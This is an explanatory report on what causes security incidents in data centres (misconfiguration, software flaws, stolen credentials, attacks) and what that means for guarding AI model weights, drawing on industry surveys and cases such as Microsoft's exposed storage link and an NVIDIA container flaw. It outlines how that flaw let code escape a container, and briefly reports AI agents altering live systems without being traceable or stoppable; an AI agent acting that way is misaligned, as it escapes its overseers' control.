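# Causes of Security Incidents in Data Centres and What They Imply for Protecting AI Model Weights

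## Model weights, the clusters that hold them, and what counts as a security incident

A data centre is a building that houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with the power and cooling they need. AI companies train their models in data centres and run them there for customers. Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A company's ability to keep its weights secret depends partly on problems that affect every data centre, such as defective software, wrong settings, failed network links and intruders. Specialists disagree about which of these a company with a valuable model should tackle first.

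### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A language model turns text into numbers, passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds with. They start out close to random, and training gradually adjusts them until the output is useful. Engineers call each adjustable number a parameter and the plan of the layers the architecture. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files, which someone has to decrypt and load onto suitable machines before using them.

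Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief avoids the training cost and needs only the architecture, which may be inferable from the structure of the weights, and chips to run the model on. RAND gives an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

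A developer can disable a stolen password by changing it, but it cannot disable stolen weights. The thief has a complete copy, and nothing the developer does on its own servers affects that copy. A court might punish the thief and order the files destroyed, but nobody could confirm that no other copies existed.

The developer also loses control over how people use the model. While it runs the model itself, it can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

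RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true because weights can leak without being stolen, for example when someone with permission to hold the files posts them.

### How large the files are

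The size of a model on disk is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, which is two bytes, and can often squeeze it into one. A model with one trillion parameters therefore comes to:

- 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or
- 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte.

Either version fits on a single shop-bought hard drive. Models of this size exist. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) ran their training software with models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on as many as 512 AI chips, and in one short test with a model of 2.38 trillion.

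RAND treats the large size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) as a help to defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice or stop. Transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about eighteen and a half days at a hundredth of that speed. So a model's size helps against exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) only where somebody restricts or watches egress (the traffic that leaves a system or site).

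The files saved during training are larger still. Training runs on a cluster, a large group of linked servers and AI chips, and over weeks or months some of that equipment will fail. To avoid starting again, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A checkpoint from which training can resume also holds data used by the optimiser, the program that decides how to adjust each weight. *TierCheck* (2026) puts the total at fourteen bytes per parameter, with two for the 16-bit weight and twelve for a more precise 32-bit version of it and two running statistics. Tao and colleagues save about twelve bytes per parameter, so 166.7 billion parameters fill 1,863 gibibytes (about two terabytes) and a trillion would fill about twelve terabytes. The two-byte difference matches the size of the 16-bit weights, which software can rebuild by rounding the 32-bit ones.

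A thief who only wants to use the model needs one or two terabytes of a twelve-terabyte checkpoint.

### Where the copies lie and who can reach them

A model exists in many copies. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and sites where another organisation runs the model independently.

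During training, the working copy of the weights is split across the memory of the cluster's chips because no single chip can hold a model of this size. The researchers who run the job and the engineers who maintain the cluster can usually access it. Checkpoints are saved to shared storage in a more convenient form. Tao and colleagues designed their checkpoints so that a cluster with a different layout can load them, which would help a thief as much as it helps engineers who move a run between machines.

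According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company keeps its research weights in storage accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. More than one person must approve access, which expires after a set period, and the network allows outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when the holder doesn't need them. Practice can be looser elsewhere, and Lisa Thiergart observed in her FAR.AI talk *Security* that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware.

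Once a model goes into service, its weights are copied to more places. *CloakLM* (2026) contrasts training, which tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, with serving, which spreads the same unchanging weights over rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. Customers can send requests to these servers but have no direct route to the files. The people who run the machines have much closer access. Under OpenAI's 2024 proposals, the developer must shield the weights from cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, as well as from outsiders who might steal these employees' credentials or recruit them. This exposure is hard to avoid because nearly all the benefit of a model comes from its being online. A company therefore cannot keep a model that serves the public on a disconnected machine, as it can with the master key of a cryptocurrency wallet.

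Backups add more copies, which storage administrators can usually access and an outside supplier sometimes can. Partners hold copies too. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which scientists from three national laboratories share the machine. A classified network is probably among the safer places for a copy, but the developer no longer controls the building or the staff.

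The least secure copy of a model's weights matters most. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route that can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), therefore commits developers that sign it to keeping a secure register of every device and location that stores the parameters of an unreleased model. The European Commission notes that this part of the code concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

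Experts disagree about how many people should have access to model weights. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intend, without tampering or accidental damage. Availability means that they work when people need them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names all three as goals for the company's critical assets, including model weights. *Cyber security risks for users*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), lists corresponding aims of attackers,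 which are to steal data, corrupt it and disrupt services.

These properties can conflict. NPSA recommends isolated, offline backups of all important data as a defence against ransomware, software that locks an organisation out of its own files until it pays. This is plainly good advice for a hospital's records, but backing up model weights protects their availability by creating another copy to guard. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead puts confidentiality and integrity first in its design for sites that only run finished models. The trade-off is limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, not for general use.

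In this report, a security incident is any event that harms or threatens one of the three properties, whether or not it involves an attack. An outage is a loss of service, whatever its cause. A breach is a security incident in which data reaches someone not entitled to it.

A power cut that stops a cluster is an outage, and so a security incident in this broad sense, but it exposes no information. An intruder who copies a checkpoint and leaves everything running causes a breach without an outage, and customers notice nothing. A disk error that silently corrupts a checkpoint damages integrity without causing an outage or a breach. Criminals who copy files and then lock the originals cause both a breach and an outage. Alarms that go off when a service stops will catch the power cut at once, but they will not detect an intruder who only copies a checkpoint, which is the event that matters most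 for weights.

### Four causes, and three things that "cause" can mean

Four causes recur in this subject. The examples are invented, and all concern a store of checkpoints.

- A software fault is a defect in the code itself, including firmware, the code built into hardware. The storage program skips its permission check when a request contains an unusual character, and a stranger can read the files. Engineers call a fault that an attacker can use a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone first uses it.
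- A misconfiguration is a wrong or unsafe setting in a system that otherwise works as designed. An engineer opens a folder to the whole internet for a test and forgets to close it. Change management, the procedures for approving, testing, recording and reversing changes, is meant to catch this.
- A network failure is a loss or misdirection of connectivity, inside the data centre or outside it. A router breaks down and half the cluster loses contact with its storage.
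- A deliberate attack is an intentional attempt to get in, steal, alter or disrupt. Someone tricks an employee into revealing a password and copies the weights with it.

These four categories overlap. Faults, misconfigurations and network failures are conditions of the equipment, while an attack is something a person does, often by exploiting one of those conditions. This is why RAND's list of attack routes includes incorrect configuration. The European code's definition of "insider threats" also groups accidents with deliberate acts, covering accidental leakage of a model as well as spies and disgruntled staff.

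The word "cause" can mean three things. The primary cause is what the person reporting the event judges to be the main reason it happened. A contributing cause made the event more likely or worse. Initial access is how an intruder first got into the network, so an event without an intruder has none.

The breach at LastPass, a password-manager company, shows that an incident's primary cause, means of initial access and contributing factors can differ. According to RAND, it began with a vulnerability in a media program on an employee's personal computer, which the program's maker had fixed in an update more than two years earlier. Most people would call the primary cause a deliberate attack. Initial access came through the software flaw. The missing update contributed, as did whatever arrangement let a home computer become a path to company secrets. This route would have been closed without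 any one of the attacker, the flaw or the missed update, so a police officer and a systems administrator could correctly name different causes.

Incident counts also depend on how researchers classify causes. If intruders get into ten data centres, each time through a folder that somebody left open, researchers who classify the incidents by who was behind them will record ten attacks and no misconfigurations, while those who classify them by what was wrong with the systems will record ten misconfigurations. If respondents can select both causes, each will have a share of 100 per cent, and the shares will add up to 200 per cent.

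### The question in dispute

People disagree about which threats a company that guards frontier weights should address first. One school of thought would start with the most common causes, and so with settings and routine operations, because most incidents reported in surveys of data-centre operators begin with software, configuration or network problems. Another would start with the exploitable flaws and stolen credentials that let intruders in. People who worry most about espionage would use RAND's ranking of attackers and protection levels to design from the outset against the most capable states.

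Frequency settles the argument only if common and rare incidents do roughly equal harm, or if the same repairs prevent both. Equal harm is hard to defend, because an outage ends when service is restored, while a thief can keep a stolen model indefinitely. The argument therefore depends on whether the repairs overlap, and so on how often data thieves get in through the same ordinary faults that cause outages.

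## The view that configuration and routine operations come first

The case for starting with settings and routine operations rests mainly on surveys by the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and studies how they fail. Donnellan (2024), in *Cyber incidents are common — and often significant*, judged that most of the worst incidents operators reported to Uptime probably came from "change management issues, rather than malicious activity". For example, a flawed update takes a system down or locks out its users, or someone overlooks a security setting during a change and exposes sensitive data.

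Donnellan wrote about data centres in general, so applying his argument to model weights is an inference, though a reasonable one. Most of the protections for a checkpoint are settings. Encryption, approval by a second person and a list of permitted destinations for outgoing traffic work only if someone has switched them on for the right files and nobody has since changed them. Mistakes in these settings can go unnoticed for years, because the system still works. A company can also fix them without knowing who might attack it or how. On this view, a developer that cannot reliably restrict access to a folder has little to gain from elaborate defences against spies.

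### What operators reported in 2024

Donnellan used an online survey from April and May 2024. It had more than 900 respondents, including consultants, design engineers and suppliers, but far fewer answered the questions about incidents. The survey defined an incident as any disruption involving cybersecurity, "not necessarily direct attacks". Of 253 operators, 75 per cent reported an incident in the previous three years, 11 percentage points more than in the 2023 survey.

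Uptime also asked operators for the primary cause of their most impactful incident, and 162 answered. Network configuration and IT software each accounted for 22 per cent, or about 36 operators. Power problems and third-party IT services followed with 10 per cent each, then IT hardware with 9, and incident-handling procedures and cooling with 7 each.

Most of these incidents did little harm. About two-thirds of operators rated the harm from their worst one as minimal or negligible. In Uptime Institute's *Operators boost cybersecurity efforts, but more work is needed* (2024), 63 per cent of 158 operators put the total cost below $100,000, and 12 per cent put it above $1 million.

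The published 2024 results give categories of equipment and service but do not show how many incidents followed a badly handled change. Donnellan inferred the role of change management, calling it only "likely". A year later, Uptime published answers to more specific questions.

### What the 2025 survey added

Uptime ran its next survey from June to August 2025 and had 982 respondents in total, according to Uptime Institute's *2025 Security Survey [Results and Crosstab files]* (2025). The main findings are in Uptime Institute's *Cybersecurity incidents grow costlier amid persistent complexity* (2025). Operators could name up to three of the most common causes of their incidents over the past three years, and 388 answered this question.

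Uptime asked much the same question in 2024, but excluded operators without an incident from that year's percentages. In 2025 it included them, and they made up 30 per cent of the answers. The last column below shows the 2025 figures divided by 0.7, so that both years cover only operators who had at least one incident.

| Cause | 2024, operators with an incident (373) | 2025, all who answered (388) | 2025, recalculated for operators with an incident |
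|---|---|---|---|
| IT software | 29% | 29% | 41% |
| Network configuration | 29% | 28% | 40% |
| IT hardware | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| Cyberattack | not listed | 23% | 33% |
| Third-party IT services | 19% | 23% | 33% |
| Unauthorised access | not listed | 15% | 21% |
| Building-control and other operational systems | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| Power | 28% | not listed | – |
| Incident-handling procedures | 20% | not listed | – |
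| Cooling | 19% | not listed | – |
| Physical access | 15% | not listed | – |
| Outage that resulted in a cyberattack | 3% | not listed | – |

Software and network configuration lead in both years. The higher recalculated figures for 2025 are weak evidence of a real increase, because the list of possible answers changed as well.

The follow-up questions bear directly on Donnellan's inference. Uptime Institute asked operators what most often lay behind their software, network and third-party problems, again allowing up to three answers:

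- Of 96 operators who answered about software, 52 per cent chose configuration or change management.
- Of 95 who answered about network misconfiguration, 54 per cent chose misconfigured firewall rules. A firewall is the equipment or program that decides which network connections may pass.
- Of 78 who answered about third-party services, 40 per cent chose a misconfigured cloud service.

Each of these was the most common answer to its question, which supports Donnellan. The percentages are shares of operators, though, not of incidents, so an operator with ten software problems, two of them due to bad settings, could count towards the 52 per cent.

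Twenty-nine per cent of all operators named software, and about half of those who answered the follow-up blamed configuration or change management, so roughly 15 per cent of all operators had this problem. The same calculation gives about 15 per cent for firewall rules and 9 per cent for cloud settings. Together, the three causes affected about 15 per cent of operators if the same operators gave all three answers, or about 39 per cent if different operators gave each one. The share who named a cyberattack, 23 per cent, is within that range. The true figure for configuration is probably towards the upper end of the range or above it, because operators could also choose misconfigured applications, default configurations and several similar answers. Even so, the survey does not establish that bad settings affect more operators than attacks do.

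Operators gave a different answer when Uptime Institute asked only about attacks. In *OT security* (2025), a third named phishing, deceptive messages that trick staff, as the primary cause of their most impactful cyberattack. Eleven per cent named misconfigured systems, the same share that named malware, including ransomware. Someone who puts configuration first can reply that the damage from phishing depends on what the victim's account can open, which is also a matter of configuration. That may well be right, but the survey did not test it.

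Two other results support this view. Of 279 operators, 57 per cent have data-centre operations staff carry out security tasks, while 43 per cent use a dedicated security team. More than half of 162 operators told Uptime Institute that better staff skills or training would have prevented their most impactful incident. In many data centres, therefore, the same people install updates, edit firewall rules and carry out the security plan, so improving their routine work also improves how they carry out that plan.

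Uptime Institute's *2026 Security Survey [Results and Crosstab files]* (2026) covers 826 respondents, but only subscribers can see the results, so the 2025 figures are the latest public ones. Uptime's analysts have not changed their general diagnosis. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found that a growing majority of operators with a recent impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

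### Where other industry rankings put misconfiguration

For a time, cloud-security specialists agreed that configuration was the biggest security problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked "misconfiguration and inadequate change control" as the top threat to cloud computing in 2024, up from third in its previous list.

In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance ranked inadequate identity and access management first, attacks enhanced by AI second, and misconfiguration fifth. Misconfiguration ranked higher in the 2024 list, but that list is now outdated as support for the view that configuration and routine operations come first.

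The fall is smaller than it looks, because a setting that gives someone too much access can count as either a configuration or an identity problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing Survey Report 2026* (2026) includes excessive permissions and poorly managed credentials in its leading category. An engineer who gives a program access to every file when it needs only one has made a configuration error, but the Alliance would probably now classify it under identity. Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026) also reports the Alliance's caution that the 2024 and 2026 categories do not correspond one to one. Both lists record professionals' concerns rather than counts of incidents.

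The same overlap appears in the list of web-application risks from OWASP (2025), which publishes guidance for software developers. Broken access control ranks first and security misconfiguration second. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* describes broken access control as a failure to enforce users' permissions, and gives unchanged default passwords, open cloud storage and needlessly exposed services as examples of misconfiguration. The 2026 and 2025 lists together give good support to the claim that wrong permissions and settings are a leading danger, but much less support to the narrower claim that misconfiguration, counted separately, comes first.

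### How a wrong setting exposes stored weights

A wrong setting can make weights available to strangers before anyone has tried to steal them. The files are then exposed, and the exposure becomes a breach when someone without permission first opens them. That person may be a thief, a curious employee or a security researcher who reports the problem. The three examples below are invented.

Cloud storage normally requires users to sign in. To share files with someone who has no account, an engineer can create a signed link, which is a web address that ends in a long code. The storage service checks the code but doesn't check who is using it. Suppose an engineer wants to send one small test file to a partner. She creates a link to the whole storage account because that takes fewer steps, sets it to expire in ten years so that it won't break, and pastes it into a public web page. The account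 contains nothing sensitive at the time. Eight months later, a colleague who has never heard of the link saves a model checkpoint there, and anyone who finds the web page can download it. A review of the colleague's change alone would have found nothing wrong.

**An over-broad role.** A role is a named set of permissions that a company attaches to a person or a program. An engineer builds a dashboard that displays training logs, and the program needs permission to read one folder. He cannot work out which permission that is, so he gives the program a role that can read everything in storage. The dashboard works, and he moves on. Two hundred employees and contractors can open the dashboard, which has a box for typing the location of a log file. Any of them can type the location of a checkpoint instead and download it, without stealing a password or defeating any control. Errors of this kind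 tend to survive because extra permissions, unlike missing ones, don't cause a failure that somebody has to fix.

**An open firewall rule.** Some storage servers accept any request from inside the cluster without a password, because their designers relied on the firewall to keep strangers out. An engineer fixing a storage fault from home might add a temporary rule that admits connections from any address, then forget to remove it. Automated programs constantly scan the internet for systems that respond, and one of them will eventually reach the server. Data Center Knowledge cites a count by Cyble Research Labs of more than 20,000 data-centre management and monitoring systems that were reachable from the internet in 2022. Those systems control equipment such as cooling and power and do not store weights, but similar mistakes can expose a storage server.

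Rules for outgoing traffic matter too. If an engineer widens the list of approved destinations to get a software download working, someone who has gained access to a two-terabyte model can send it out over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in an afternoon.

Companies increasingly let AI agents make changes of this sort. Wagner (2026), in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments*, reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. It found businesses letting agents change code and live systems without being able to trace the agents or stop them quickly. Change management depends on knowing who changed what and being able to reverse it, so if the finding holds for AI developers, it strengthens the case for attending to routine operations first.

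### How Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes

The best-documented example of the storage-link error comes from Microsoft's AI research division. The cloud-security firm Wiz, which found the error, published a detailed account in September 2023, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

The researchers wanted to share some open-source models for recognising images, so they put the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and linked to the models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token, Azure's version of the signed code described above. Whoever creates a SAS token chooses which files it gives access to, what the holder may do with them and when it expires.

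All three choices were far too permissive. The link opened the entire storage account instead of just the folder of public models. It let anyone who had it read, overwrite and delete files. The researchers first published it on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021, which would have limited the exposure to about fifteen months. On 6 October 2021, someone extended the expiry date to 2051.

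Besides the public models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would fit in 38 terabytes nineteen times, and its full training checkpoint would fit three times.

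An administrator who checked the account would have seen it listed as private, although anyone with the link could access it. When a user creates this type of token, the browser fetches the account's master key and signs the link on the user's own computer, so Azure keeps no record that the token exists. To cancel it, an administrator has to replace the master key, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Azure logs the use of such links only if someone has turned on logging for that account.

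The permission to overwrite files also put the models' integrity at risk. The models were in a file format that can run code when loaded. According to Wiz, an intruder could have inserted malicious code into the models, and everyone who downloaded them from Microsoft's page would have run it.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, almost three years after the researchers first published it. Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data was exposed and that neither Azure Storage nor the token feature had a vulnerability, which makes this a misconfiguration in the strict sense. Microsoft also said that its own scanner had detected the link, but the finding was recorded as a false alarm. Neither company said whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link.

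The remedies Microsoft recommended are all routine. Staff should limit a link to the files the recipient needs, grant only the necessary permissions, set the link to expire within an hour and have a plan for cancelling it. Wiz added that public files belong in a separate storage account. Limiting the link to the public folder would have been enough to prevent the exposure, no matter who tried to use it. Microsoft had at least one other link of this kind. Trend Micro, another security company, has described working with Microsoft on a separate case of over-permissive storage tokens.

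The case shows that skilled AI researchers at a company with a large security staff can leave terabytes of data exposed for years. It is weaker evidence about secret weights, because Microsoft wanted people to download the models in the account, and the private files were there by accident.

### Whether such errors reach the best-guarded files

A frontier developer could fairly object that it does not store its most valuable weights alongside laptop backups. A forgotten link in a research group's storage account would not give access to files protected by the approval rules and traffic limits that OpenAI describes. If routine errors happen mostly in casually managed systems, a high count of them is weak evidence about the systems that hold the most valuable weights.

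People who put configuration first reply that the weights are copied to more places as a model moves from training into service. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told The Record that development teams now handle and share so much data that cases like Microsoft's are increasingly hard to monitor and avoid. Businesses in general also place slightly more of their IT workloads with cloud and shared data-centre providers (46 per cent) than in their own data centres (44 per cent), according to an Uptime finding reported in *Most corporate IT is off premises* (Dubie, 2026). Outsiders often have access to companies' own sites too, since 38 per cent of the 278 operators who answered an Uptime Institute survey in 2025 let suppliers connect to their internal networks.

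Securing the main copy of a model cannot make up for having many weaker copies. If a developer has fifty copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of being exposed by a wrong setting, the chance that at least one is exposed in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Making the main copy perfectly secure lowers this only to 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, still about 39 per cent, while deleting forty copies lowers it to about 10 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Real errors are also not independent, because engineers often set up many stores from the same template and so repeat the same mistake in all of them.

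A careless error can also endanger model weights indirectly, by exposing the keys to the place where they are stored. The Stack reported that the exposed Microsoft backups contained passwords and keys for several other systems, including keys to further Azure storage accounts. Someone who found such a key could use it to open a better-guarded account. Microsoft said that the incident had put no other internal service at risk, so these keys may have been out of date or of little use.

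The reply shows that routine errors can expose valuable weights, but how often they do is much harder to estimate. Uptime's respondents work in banking, telecommunications, government and many other fields, and the published results do not report separately on companies that train frontier models. Even for plain outages, Donnellan and colleagues describe the frequency and causes of failures at AI training sites as "not yet well understood". A developer with few copies of its weights and strict controls on each could have far fewer exposures than a typical data centre, while one whose researchers move checkpoints freely could have more.

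Uptime still takes the threat from attackers seriously. Uptime Institute's *Seven fallacies of data center cybersecurity* (2025) warns that many operators are overconfident about their ability to withstand modern attacks, and that the growth of AI data centres makes the industry a more attractive target.

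## The view that exploitable software flaws and stolen credentials come first

Uptime asks operators about disruptions of every kind, while breach investigators start from a known intrusion and trace how the intruder got in. People who rely on the investigators' findings would prioritise fixing the software flaws that intruders use and stopping intruders from logging in with stolen credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity).

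Proponents of this view argue that an outage doesn't give anyone a copy of a model's weights, and that a wrong setting does so only if someone exploits it. They conclude that a developer that wants to keep its weights secret should look at how outsiders got into other organisations and close the most common routes first.

### What Verizon counted

The largest collection of such cases is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecoms company, combines its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases with records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law-enforcement agencies and insurance brokers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including more than 22,000 breaches. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised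 party, so an open folder does not count unless someone can be shown to have read it.

Verizon (2026) found that intruders first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 per cent of cases, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, while abuse of credentials fell from 22 per cent to 13 per cent. Verizon says this is the first time in its report's 19 years that vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials.

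Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon began to list pretexting as a separate category. Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone, and many of those calls end with the victim handing over a password. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16 per cent. Pretexting accounted for 6 per cent and phishing for 16 per cent.

These figures also describe only the first step of a breach. Suppose an intruder breaks into one server through a flaw, finds an administrator's password there and uses it to open a second server. The figures would count this as exploitation, even though the intruder used a stolen password to reach the second server. When Verizon counted credential abuse at any stage of a breach, the share rose to 39 per cent. People who hold this view therefore pair flaws with credentials.

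### How many breaches were accidents

The 31 and 13 per cent exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access, so neither figure can be compared directly with a share for accidents, but the counts can be. Verizon attributes 1,750 of its 22,625 breaches, or 8 per cent, to error (elsewhere it gives the share as "nearly 9%"). The 31 per cent applies to roughly 20,000 breaches, so about 6,200 began with an exploited flaw, about three and a half times as many as began with an accident.

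That ratio is the strongest figure for this view, but it probably overstates the gap. For the 2026 edition, Verizon collected far more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups' activity, which adds attacks to the total but no accidents. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be over-represented in its data for this reason. The share for error was 25 per cent in the 2024 edition and 12 per cent in the 2025 edition, and greater care by employees seems unlikely to explain a threefold fall between the 2024 and 2026 editions.

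The accidents are also poor evidence about the risks to model weights. The most common were sending data to the wrong person, misconfiguring a data store and losing a device or document, and 98 per cent of the error breaches involved personal data. An AI developer can learn very little from a hospital posting a letter to the wrong address. The misconfigured stores are more relevant because they resemble the case of Microsoft's storage link. According to Verizon, security researchers find most of these, and nobody knows how often someone else copied the data first.

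### Suppliers and slow repairs

Third parties had a part in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent. Verizon's definition covers suppliers that hold the victim's data, have a connection into the victim's network, or supplied the software containing the flaw that the intruder used. The figure therefore includes breaches in which nobody hacked a supplier. Most breaches through an exploited flaw are in the last group, so the 48 per cent and the 31 per cent overlap heavily.

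A 2025 campaign combined the first two. Intruders stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool. A token is a digital key that lets one program act for a customer inside another. The intruders used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts and copy their data. Customers who had installed every update on their own machines could still have lost their data.

Repairs are slow, and they got slower. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws on it:

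| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a listed flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of listed flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws that the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

The last row explains much of the change in the other two. Organisations had almost 50 per cent more flaws to deal with, and their capacity did not keep up. There also seems to be a limit to how quickly they can fix flaws. In each of the four years that Verizon compared, 60 to 70 per cent of detected cases were still open after a week, despite new tools and pressure from regulators.

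Credential problems last even longer. Half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months to disappear. This result equally supports the view that configuration comes first. A stolen key works until somebody cancels it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into a company in late 2025 with access keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password-management provider.

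### Two other views of the same year

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates intrusions for the organisations that suffer them. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Where investigators could establish the first step of an intrusion, exploits were the most common for the sixth year running, at 32 per cent of cases. Voice phishing came second at 11 per cent, and stolen credentials fell from 16 per cent to 9 per cent.

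This source agrees closely with Verizon on exploits, but the two are not fully independent. Both cover a 2025 campaign in which criminals used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for running a company's finances and operations, to break into more than 100 organisations. A single serious flaw in a popular product can shift the percentages in several reports at once.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* covers a narrower population, the systems that customers run on its cloud. In the first half of 2025, weak or missing credentials led with 47.1 per cent, followed by misconfiguration with 29.4 per cent. In the second half, flaws in software that customers had installed rose from 2.9 per cent to 44.5 per cent.

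A jump that large within a year should be treated with caution. Google Cloud describes the data as a subset of what it observed and doesn't give the number of cases. It suggests that its own safer default settings may have pushed attackers towards software flaws. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an informal commentary by a Google Cloud insider, predicts that some readers will attribute the change to AI and warns that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct". One possible explanation is React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites. Within about 48 hours of its disclosure, intruders were using it to install cryptocurrency miners on victims' servers.

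A second set of figures in the same Google Cloud publication shows the opposite pattern. The figures come from Mandiant's work on incidents in major cloud services and in software that a supplier hosts for its customers. Identity problems gave intruders access in 83 per cent of those incidents, and exploits did so in only 2 per cent.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Google Cloud, customers' systems, second half of 2025 | Mandiant, cloud and hosted software, second half of 2025 |
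|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 44.5% | 2% |
| Stolen, weak or missing credentials | 13% | 9% | 27.2% | 21% |
| Phishing by email | 16% (all phishing) | 6% | not listed | 12% |
| Deception by voice or invented story | 6% | 11% | not listed | 17% |
| Compromised third party | counted separately | 5% | not listed | 21% |
| Misconfiguration | counted separately, under error | not listed | 21% | 7% |

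The most likely explanation for the last two columns is who does the patching. A customer that rents bare servers has to update the programs it installs on them, and often doesn't. With hosted software, the supplier handles updates, so attackers are left with the customer's accounts as a target.

An AI developer has both kinds of system. OpenAI said in 2024 that it kept its research weights in cloud storage. Checkpoints stored that way resemble the systems in the last column, so stolen credentials should worry the developer most. A cluster that runs dozens of programs the developer installed itself is closer to the systems in the Google Cloud column. Whether to fix software flaws or protect credentials first depends on where a given copy of the weights is stored, and a ranking for "the average breach" can mislead for either system.

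### The extra software on an AI cluster

None of these datasets reports separately on AI clusters. The products behind the flaws that Mandiant met most often in 2025 were SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which are ordinary office and business systems. A developer that runs them has the same problem as any other company. It also runs software that most companies don't have:

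- Container tools. A container packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the same machine. Extra tools connect containers to the AI chips.
- Model-serving programs, which receive users' requests and run the model. They need the weights in usable form, so an intruder who controls one usually has no encryption left to break.
- Job schedulers, which decide which machines run which task. Anyone who can submit a job may be able to run their own code beside the weights.
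- Remote management controllers, small separate computers inside each server that let an administrator restart or reinstall it from a distance. They work underneath the operating system, where the server's own security software cannot watch them.

In July 2025, Wiz, the firm that found Microsoft's exposed link, disclosed a serious flaw in the first kind. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use NVIDIA's chips. It broke the boundary between a container and the machine it runs on.

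When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host machine with full administrator rights. The helper accepted some settings written by whoever built the container. One standard Linux setting tells a program to load an extra file of code before it does anything else. An attacker could put a malicious file in the container and use that setting to make the helper run it on the host as administrator. Wiz did this with only three lines in the file that describes how to build the container.

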